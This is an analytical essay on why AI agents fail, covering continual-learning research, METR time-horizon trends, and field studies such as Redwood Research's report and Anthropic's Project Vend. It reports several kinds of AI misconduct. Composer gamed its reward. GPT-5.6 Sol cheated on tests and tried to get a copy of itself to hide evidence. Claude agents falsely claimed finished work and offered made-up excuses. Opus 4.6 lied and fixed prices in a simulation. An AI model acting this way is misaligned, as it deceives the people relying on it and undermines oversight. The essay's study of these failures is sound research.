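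To measure forgetting, the researchers taught the model a set of new facts and then retested it on Natural Questions, a set of general questions people had typed into Google. Adjusting all the weights cut the model's score by 89%. Training a small set of extra weights, the usual way to save compute, cut it by 71%. The sparse update cut it by 11% and taught the new facts about as well. That is a large improvement, but an agent that learns on the job needs many updates. If each update cut the remaining score by 11%, the model would keep only 31% of its original score after ten. The experiment also used a small model and short factual questions, so it can't show whether an agent would convert its tenth program better than its first.

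Other methods let a model take part in its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system from MIT researchers in which a model writes its own training data and then trains on it. In one experiment, a model with seven billion weights read a passage of text, wrote notes on what the passage implied, and was trained on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that led to the best answers when the model could no longer see the passage. The model then answered 47.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. Its answers about earlier passages got worse as updates accumulated. A developer could leave a single passage in the context window, so the method would matter mainly when there is too much text to keep there.

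In a preprint of November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues went further and let a model edit its weights directly, with all training tools switched off. In each session, the model received its 27 billion weights as data, along with graded answers to practice math problems. It wrote programs that changed some of the weights, and could run the altered version up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing the edit. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems the model hadn't seen.

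Most sessions went less well. Of eight sessions reported under that procedure, three ended in a submitted edit and five in a withdrawal, and one of the three edits gained only half a point. Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made one that broke them. The Rio Times notes that each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't add up. The experiment therefore tested whether a model can change itself usefully, but not whether it can keep doing so.

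In a related but more dramatic result from MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a test of 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. An edit that small is unlikely to have taught the small model much mathematics. It more probably brought out an ability the model already had, as a few good demonstrations did with Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models. If so, changing a model's weights after release can be elicitation, and the gain shouldn't count as evidence for a new way of learning.

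Google's designs alter the network itself. Titans, from December 2024, puts a small memory module beside a frozen main model. The module changes its own weights during use whenever the text differs enough from its predictions. Nested Learning, from November 2025, extends this to layers that update at different speeds, so that fast layers take in new material while slow ones preserve the old. HOPE, a model built this way, beat ordinary transformers on several benchmarks. But it was small, with between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, and the tests didn't cover learning new skills in realistic settings. The publication Transformer reported that the roboticist Chris Paxton said it still seemed far from usable beyond toy tasks, and that Ali Behrouz, the lead author, doubted the method would be enough for continual learning.

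### Learning in products

The code editor Cursor has the nearest thing to continual learning in a widely used agent. It trains its own model, Composer, by reinforcement learning on what users do with the model's work, and produces a new version every five hours. Because it learns from real users, the company does not have to simulate the person giving the instructions, which it considers the hardest part of a training environment to build. In a comparison with users, they kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, according to a summary on daily.dev.

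Those gains are small, and the training also taught Composer to game its reward. It learned to issue broken commands when a proper attempt might have been penalized, and to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions. A model that keeps learning from an imperfect reward can therefore keep developing misaligned behavior after release, when fewer people are testing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect similar problems from learning that isn't intended to cause harm. For example, a coding agent that helps with security research might become better at attacks as a side effect.

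Cursor's method is also a borderline case of continual learning, because every user gets the same new version. Composer can improve at programming in general without remembering what a particular team taught it yesterday. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a developer's new releases from their definition because the system doesn't adapt by itself. The startup Trajectory offers a more specialised service. Customers connect an open model to their own software and collect feedback, and the platform retrains the model on it. Inc. Russia reports that the legal software company Harvey uses the service for contract analysis, and that the founders insist on keeping people in control of the training.

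As of late November 2026, none of the largest AI companies appears to have released a flagship model that rewrites its weights as each customer uses it. ChatGPT and its rivals use stored text to remember earlier conversations. Cost and security may explain part of the delay, so the research hasn't necessarily failed. But the lack of such a product means that the strongest agents have become much more capable without this kind of learning.

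### Models of a different kind

The small recursive networks that did well on earlier ARC puzzles need the least computing power of the alternatives to language models. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (2025), has about seven million weights, several thousand times fewer than a typical open language model. It starts with a rough answer and an internal scratchpad and passes both through the same network many times, correcting the answer as it goes. It solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than several leading language models of the time.

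ARC Prize gave an award to an even more unusual system, CompressARC, which has no pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains a new network by searching for the most compact description of the grids. It solved roughly 20 to 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Both systems show how much a small network can learn from a few examples through repeated refinement.

The lead over language models didn't last. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% and 90.4% on the same two benchmarks, according to The Decoder, but the comparison is unfair to the small networks because Opus 5 used vastly more computing power. A fairer comparison is between an ordinary transformer and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a predecessor of Jolicoeur-Martineau's network with 27 million weights. ARC Prize tested the model in 2025 and found that a transformer of similar size did nearly as well in its place. Most of the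 benefit came from refining the answer repeatedly and from training on the puzzles' own examples, and language models can use both methods. Neither small network can read an instruction or use a tool, so their scores are weak evidence about agent work in general.

World models have come closer to acting in the real world. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), part of the line of research that Yann LeCun favours, learned from more than a million hours of internet video. It was trained to predict an internal summary of the hidden parts of each clip rather than their individual pixels. The researchers then trained it on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings so that it could predict the effects of a movement.

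To pick up a cup, the system takes in pictures of the current scene and the goal. It predicts the results of many short sequences of movements and chooses the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. The arm carries out the first movement, then the system takes in a new picture and plans again. In laboratories that were new to it, the system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80% of attempts. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with four minutes for a system that planned by generating video.

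This is good evidence that a learned world model can plan with little practice. But a person had to supply the goal as a picture, and the experiment compared the model with other robot systems, not with a language-model agent given the same computing power. It also didn't test anything like several hours of unfamiliar office work.

Language models have also begun to build their own world models. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze-like game, then added rules for fighting the guards and predicting the patrols. Another of its programs checked those predictions against what happened. None of this required a change to the model's architecture. But the rules of such a game fit into a few short files. V-JEPA 2's approach is more promising for predicting things that don't, such as how a cup slips or a customer reacts.

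## Benchmark results and analyses of how agents fail

Few developers publish controlled experiments on agents, but nearly all publish benchmark scores. A single score shows only how often an agent succeeded, but comparing scores can show whether progress has slowed, how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. These patterns give some clues about why agents fail, though most are consistent with more than one of the three routes.

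### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress in agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

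P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*)^*β*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *T* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *T*, the formula gives one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task in human time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't usually work for 12 hours, because agents tend to be several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

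The first five figures below come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
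| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or 3.3-fold growth a year. After adding longer tasks in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November, and Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which gave METR little evidence for an upper limit. Lee warned in April that the recent acceleration might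 be a statistical artefact.

The trend is the best evidence for the same-recipe route. In March 2025, when the leading horizon was about an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributed agents' failures more to trouble stringing actions together than to missing skills. That is the kind of weakness a new paradigm was supposed to fix. Over the next year and a half, horizons grew about fortyfold, even though the leading agents were still language models that stopped learning after release.

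However, "the same recipe" includes one large change. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, to think at length before answering, and growth sped up at about that time. If this training counts as a new paradigm, the faster growth could be evidence for the paradigm route. If growth sped up because developers moved computing power into reinforcement learning, it may slow once they have little left to move.

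METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 for signs of a slowdown. It saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but it had little confidence in this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

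The trend doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from better aims and how much from greater ability. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that used to abandon a failing build and now repairs it may have learned to find the fault, or it may have stopped settling for a partial result.

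### Judgement and messy work

METR's original tasks were self-contained and had answers a computer could check. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

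This is consistent with all three routes. Models may not try hard when nobody can easily check the answer, as Redwood Research suspects. Developers may have trained them too little on such work, because reinforcement learning needs a score. Or models may lack whatever lets a researcher recognise a question worth asking. The second explanation both supports and weakens the case for the same-recipe route, because more training of the present kind would help only if somebody found a way to grade judgement.

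Critics have argued since the first version that METR's tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences from real work that METR itself had listed: the tasks involve no other agents, rarely limit resources, and rarely punish mistakes. The rarity of penalties matters for the paradigm route, because a benchmark that allows endless retries would barely reward a better world model. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. This affects the length of the horizons more than their growth. If everyone in the sample took twice as long as a typical programmer, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same.

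Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data on research tasks inside AI companies. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and finds one of about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert may be up to ten times faster. Even after correcting for this, the benchmark estimates are three or four times too long.

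Kelly Hong (2026) reports a similar shortfall in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of capabilities.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the price of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

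| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three rows differ in how they count cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task, of which two succeed honestly, three fail honestly and five involve cheating. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the agent had the same ability but never cheated, some of the five attempts might have succeeded and others failed, so its true rate would be between 20% and 70%.

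The first and last rows of the table are limits of the same kind. If Sol could have done honestly everything it cheated on, bad aims were hiding most of its ability, and better ones would have raised its measured horizon more than twentyfold. If Sol cheated only where it was stuck, better aims would have made it admit failure and left the horizon at 11.3 hours. The results therefore don't show whether better alignment would have raised the horizon greatly or not at all. Discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated doesn't solve the problem, because that assumes the tasks it cheated on were no harder for it than the rest.

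METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far above 16 hours, the limit of the range in which METR trusts its suite, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data. The lowest depends on METR catching every cheat, and the amount of cheating may depend on the wording of the prompt and the task. METR also judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which counts against the upper end of the range. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

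METR could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. A lower cheating rate in the next model would be less informative. METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to evade detection, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

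The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simpler account of METR's data. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time, and that one failure ruins the task. This is the compounding-error argument with minutes in place of steps, and it gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

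P(success) = 2^(−*t* / *T*)

The 80% horizon follows directly. Setting the left side to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *T* × log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32 *T*

So an agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take a little under an hour. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be about one seventieth as long as the 50% horizon. Ord found that this model fitted the early data fairly well for agents but less well for people, whose success fell more slowly on long tasks. He suggested that people might be better at recovering from a failed step.

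Later models fit worse. The figures below are all from METR's original suite. tdo (2025) gives those for the first two models in *tdko's Shortform*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for the third.

| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| o3 | 20 min | 1 h 32 min | 0.22 |
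| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |

If Claude Opus 4.5 had a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half, but it was actually 27 minutes. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only a third.

Some of this may be an artefact of METR's method. Its suite had few long tasks, and METR thought the upper limit for Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, was probably noise. METR also fits one curve to tasks of every length. If a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

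Tasks of the same length may differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, Ord's model would predict that each attempt was close to a coin toss, and that six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3 to 7% of the time. In METR's data this happened with about two thirds of the tasks. GPT-5's success therefore depended heavily on what the task required, not just on its length.

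Agents might also fail some tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a faulty grader, an ambiguous instruction or a habit of cheating. If an agent failed 16% of tasks of every length this way and otherwise followed Ord's curve, the ratio would be 0.09, as it is for Opus 4.5. But a 16% failure rate on even the shortest tasks is hard to reconcile with METR's 2025 finding that models of the time succeeded on nearly all tasks that took a person under four minutes.

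OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks depart from Ord's model in the same direction. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours and 35% of tasks of four to eight. Under the model's constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task should square the chance of success, so 46% should have fallen to 21%. Researchers may have raised the figure for longer tasks by giving agents only the ones that suited them. The kind of work also made a large difference, with success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code to run models for users.

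An agent that fails the same task six times in a row needs something that more attempts won't supply. It could need a skill or a different aim. For example, an agent that always stops once the tests pass will keep failing tasks whose tests are incomplete.

### Errors that breed more errors

Ord's model treats failures as independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with a simple task that required no planning or special knowledge. Each model was given a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received some of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Models that were almost perfect on the first turn made more and more mistakes as the turns went by.

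To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to control the share of wrong answers in it. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one. Even with a completely correct record, accuracy fell over a long run, so length itself was also a cause. Larger models lost less accuracy as runs got longer, but their earlier errors still made new ones more likely. Earlier errors had little effect on reasoning models.

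A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text as it began, and a text with many errors usually has more of them later. Training that developers already use fixed the problem, which favours keeping the current training recipe over a new paradigm. A harness that removed mistakes from the record should also help.

It is less clear whether this counts as a failure of alignment. Codex was classed as misaligned because it wrote worse code after buggy prompts. By the same test, a model that can add but copies its own arithmetic mistakes is misaligned. But nothing suggests that the model is pursuing some other goal, and trying to correct its values would probably not fix the problem.

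### Failing the same way twice

The split that Hägele and colleagues drew in *The Hot Mess of AI*, between errors that recur and errors that vary, is easy to calculate for a task that an agent either passes or fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, then

- bias² = (1 − *p*)²
- variance = *p*(1 − *p*)
- total error = 1 − *p*

Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, therefore equals *p*. It is zero for a task that the agent always fails and close to one for a task that it almost always passes. By this formula, variance accounts for at most about a sixth of GPT-5's error near its horizon, where it always failed a third of the tasks and had mixed results on another third.

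That seems to conflict with the finding by Hägele and colleagues that errors become less systematic as models reason and act for longer. But a pass-or-fail score hides much of the variation. An agent can fail a program conversion six times in six different ways, by losing a file on one attempt and misreading a data format on the next, and the formula will still count the failure as perfectly consistent. Consistency is also weak evidence about an agent's aims, because an agent that can't do a task fails it as reliably as one with other aims. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more coherent on easy tasks but not on the hardest ones. Averaging over many attempts reduced the variation, but an agent can't do this when an action is irreversible, such as deleting a directory.

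The LessWrong critic sorted such failures into three kinds by what would fix them, and expects only one kind to become more common as tasks get longer. In that kind, the agent reads an important instruction early but loses track of it over thousands of words of later work. Better memory would help, as would a harness that repeated the instruction. Researchers could test the prediction on existing transcripts. An agent that never looks for information it could easily have found is harder to classify. It may not have recognised the danger, which is a lack of ability, or it may not have cared enough to check. Better aims are clearly the remedy only when the agent has everything it needs in view and still makes the wrong choice.

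In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton ran 14 models on two benchmarks. They measured whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool, whether it can predict its own failures, and how much harm it does when it fails. Recent models completed more tasks than earlier ones but were only slightly more reliable by these measures.

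METR's original paper, by contrast, attributes much of the growth in time horizons to reliability. But METR uses the word to mean that agents finish more of their tasks, while the Princeton group tries to measure reliability separately from the success rate. An agent's success rate can rise from 40% to 60% while its users still can't predict which tasks it will get wrong.

Better alignment would probably help most with reducing harm, especially when an agent breaks a rule it has understood. Coping with a faulty tool seems to depend more on capability. Predicting its own failures could depend on either, because an agent may express too much confidence when it can't tell that its work is bad, or when its training rewarded confident answers. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports a similar ambiguity at OpenAI, where work that agents had apparently finished could contain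 mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

### Teams of agents

Some systems divide a job among several agents, such as a programmer and a tester. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues read more than 150 transcripts from such systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they sorted into flaws in the system's design, failures of coordination between agents, and failures to check the result. They call the coordination failures "inter-agent misalignment", but they don't mean that the agents had bad aims.

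Their categories describe what went wrong, and several of them could have more than one cause:

| Failure | Better aims | New or improved ability |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the earlier part of a conversation | Unlikely to help | Memory |
| Repeating steps already completed | Unlikely to help | Memory or planning |
| Not asking about an unclear request | If the agent noticed the ambiguity | If it didn't |
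| Withholding something that another agent needs | If it knew of the need | If it didn't |
| Stopping before the job is done | If it knew that work remained | If it had lost track |
| Checking the result superficially | If it could have checked properly | If it couldn't |

In most rows, the answer depends on what the agent knew at the time, which a transcript often doesn't show. The researchers also tried clearer descriptions of each agent's role and a different arrangement of the team. These changes raised the success rate of one system, ChatDev, by around 15 percentage points at best. The models stayed the same, so some of the failures had come from how people had organised the agents, though many failures remained.

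In one case, ChatDev's agents approved a chess program that ran but didn't enforce the rules of chess. A language model can recite those rules when asked, so the reviewing agent almost certainly had the information needed to find the fault. A single instruction to try a few illegal moves might have been enough to make it check.

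## Agents at work: field studies, user reports and delayed releases

People who use agents for real work see failures that no benchmark was designed to catch, and they can question the agent afterwards. But they rarely run the same job twice with only one thing changed, so they often learn what went wrong but not what would have prevented it. The most useful reports come from users who changed something and ran the job again, even informally.

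### Asking the agent whether it had finished

Redwood Research's April 2026 essay describes one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left out part of the work and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the parts it was more likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. Its final report was often a long list of accomplishments, sometimes with tick marks.

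In one job, the researcher wanted a Python program converted to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits, and made interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program still used the old ones. It added none of the interruption points and did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and in its report the agent described the leftover functions as a way to preserve compatibility.

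When the researcher asked whether it had carried out the conversion, the agent said that it hadn't. Agents often claimed success and then, when asked, immediately admitted that they hadn't followed all their instructions. Another agent built a set of questions that were each supposed to require several steps of reasoning, but it included the answer to one of the steps in the question. It showed the researcher a sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

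These admissions suggest unused ability because the question contains no information about the program or the data. If the agent can find the flaw when asked, it could probably have found it before writing the report. By the definition applied to Codex in 2021, that comes close to misalignment, at least in honest reporting. The admissions are weaker evidence that the agent could have done the missing work. When the researcher told the first agent to remove the old functions and make everything asynchronous, it again did only part of the job without saying so, and he had to prompt it several more times.

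The question may also act as a hint. The essay mentions that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a sign that there is one, and that one model kept asking where the problem was when there was none. A model that always denied having finished would seem perceptive if it were asked only about unfinished jobs. A fair test would include the same question after finished jobs and count how often the model wrongly denied having finished. This objection is weaker for the flawed questions, because the agent there named a specific fault.

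The researcher also tried to get more finished work out of the same model. Telling it to be thorough often had no effect. A checklist helped, and a second agent that reviewed the work helped more, though the first agent sometimes answered the reviewer with excuses, such as time limits that didn't exist. He then set the harness to keep the agent working until it stated that it had completed the checklist, but sometimes the statement was false. His final arrangement also divided the work into smaller jobs and created new ones for anything missing. This mostly solved the problem but made the work slower and the results bloated.

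Opus 4.5's weights hadn't changed, so it must have been able to do more than it did by default. But smaller jobs also give an agent less to keep track of, so the improvement doesn't show that only its aims were limiting it.

The larger context window of Opus 4.6 raises the same difficulty. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its window of 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at 500,000 to 700,000. It left far fewer jobs badly incomplete, and the researcher attributes most of this improvement to the larger window, with only a moderate change in the tendency to stop early. So extra memory helped the agent finish more work, even though stopping early looks like a problem of motivation. He suggests that the limited window may also have produced that tendency. If the harnesses used in training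 cut off attempts that outgrew the window, agents that wrapped up early would have earned more reward.

He also lists cases he couldn't classify. Agents given a hard task with complicated constraints often relaxed the constraints until the result was worthless. He thinks this happened partly because they didn't understand the task and partly because training had let them get away with not checking. Agents also avoided testing whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests that were sure to pass. They may have learned to avoid failed tests, or they may just have had poor judgement about testing. When a reviewing agent didn't point out another agent's cheating, he couldn't tell whether it was unable or unwilling to. He is more confident that an agent is misaligned when it conceals its own cheating.

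In his experience, Opus 4.6 cheated much more than its predecessor, and on some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. But he had started giving agents harder work at about the time of its release, so he can't say how much the model had changed. He also used agents in an unusual way, often leaving them to run for long periods on work that was at the edge of their ability, hard to check and unlike ordinary software engineering. He expects people who work closely with an agent on everyday programming to see fewer of these problems. The essay is therefore good evidence that the failures occur, but not of how common they are.

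### A shop run by an agent

In Redwood Research's cases, the agent served one person, but in Anthropic's vending trials it had to serve an owner who wanted a profit and customers who wanted bargains. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and its partner Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small office shop, where it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Its instructions clearly stated that its task was to generate profits, according to a line Willison quotes in a post also called *Project Vend*. Yet the shop lost money in its first phase, partly because staff talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

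The Decoder reports that the agent, which also granted discounts, turned down $100 for a product worth $15. Eagerness to please could explain the discounts, but refusing the offer neither pleased the customer nor made a profit, so poor judgement is the more likely cause.

In the second phase, losses became rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models and given the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic had also told the agent to research prices and delivery times before answering a request, and considers this one of the most effective changes. Staff had also grown tired of haggling. Because so much changed at once, it is unclear whether the results improved because the agent was more capable, because it was less compliant or only because its customers were easier to deal with.

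Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper agent a manager, another copy of the same model with instructions to enforce financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, replacing some of the discounts and giveaways. Anthropic notes that the manager shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, and a second agent is a weak check on the first if both make the same mistakes.

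The onion contract is harder to diagnose. An engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large purchase of onions in January, and both agents agreed enthusiastically. They dropped the plan only when someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They may not have known about the law, or they may have been too keen on the customer's idea to think of it. If the same model answered correctly when asked about the law in a separate conversation, that would rule out ignorance, though the agents might still have been unable to recall the law at the right moment.

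Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend trying to be nice. If so, training the agent to put the owner's instructions first should make it a better shopkeeper. Results from a simulated vending business give this idea some support but also show its danger. According to *GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the two models' safety reports, Opus 4.6 earned significantly more money in the simulation than earlier models, partly by lying, fixing prices and exploiting partners. It promised one customer a refund and then debated whether to pay the $3.50. Ruthlessness can't explain all of its profits, because it was also a newer model. It followed the instruction to maximise profit literally, but few real owners would want a shop run this way.

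### Two rejected papers

Eagerness to please explains little of what happened in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two papers. Neither paper was public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had submitted them to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and they reviewed the agents' work as if it were another submission. One question concerned the characters, or personas, that a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given a new kind of data.

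Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

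The agents had started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own early approaches. They gave up on the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it decided that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about its negative results.

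The agents could also ask another AI for reviews. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have started again.

This differs from the overselling in Redwood Research's account. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents tended to abandon attractive claims that their results didn't support. Subagents misrepresented results in five cases, but the main agent caught them all. In the toy model's terms, the problem seems to have been *a* (ability) more than *d* (follow-through), since an agent that can't recognise a worthwhile experiment won't produce good research even if it is honest and tries to do what the user wants.

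Some evidence points the other way. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected it again. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was similar to reward hacking. It let the agent deliver a finished paper without solving the problem, and the task didn't allow it to submit nothing. Kirgis and colleagues instead suggest that agents misjudge time because they learned about work from the writing of people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours as an agent can.

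A rerun with another model helps distinguish these explanations. The team gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, and restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults. Persistence alone therefore didn't make the research good. The test was far from perfect, because the agent spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left for larger experiments or for writing.

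The results don't show whether more training would be enough. In pilot runs, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers without extended reasoning, which suggests that familiar methods can still bring gains. AI reviewers could also provide the missing grader for research, if they can recognise good work. These two experiments don't test that ability, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right both times.

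Kirgis and colleagues also cite a result that favours the paradigm route. Researchers at Epoch AI let leading models keep notes on a complex board game, but the models played no better after 30 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, however, learned quickly in the ARC-AGI-3 games, so the weakness may be specific to the models or the game that Epoch AI tested.

The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The collaborators disagreed about what to call the central failure. They suggested lack of creativity, short-sightedness and an inability to abandon an idea, among other things, and each of these would call for a different remedy.

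### How often people step in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that 68% of deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Between July and October 2025, the researchers studied 20 cases in depth and received 306 valid survey responses, but they based their main survey results on the 86 that described systems in production or pilot use. They recruited respondents at events for agent developers, through an online course and on professional networks, so the sample isn't representative of all companies.

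The number of steps shows how people have chosen to use agents, which may be well short of what the agents can do. People may set a low limit because they distrust the agent, because a rule requires a signature or because the job is short. The survey also predates most of the growth in time horizons during 2026, and a company that still uses the same limit may not have reconsidered it.

More recently, in September 2026, OpenAI reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that its own agents completed successfully. If the same share applied in October, when agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of that length, they completed fewer than 18% of them without help. This suggests that success rates can overstate how much an agent can do alone. But people step in for many reasons, from correcting an error to supplying a password, and the figure doesn't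 separate them.

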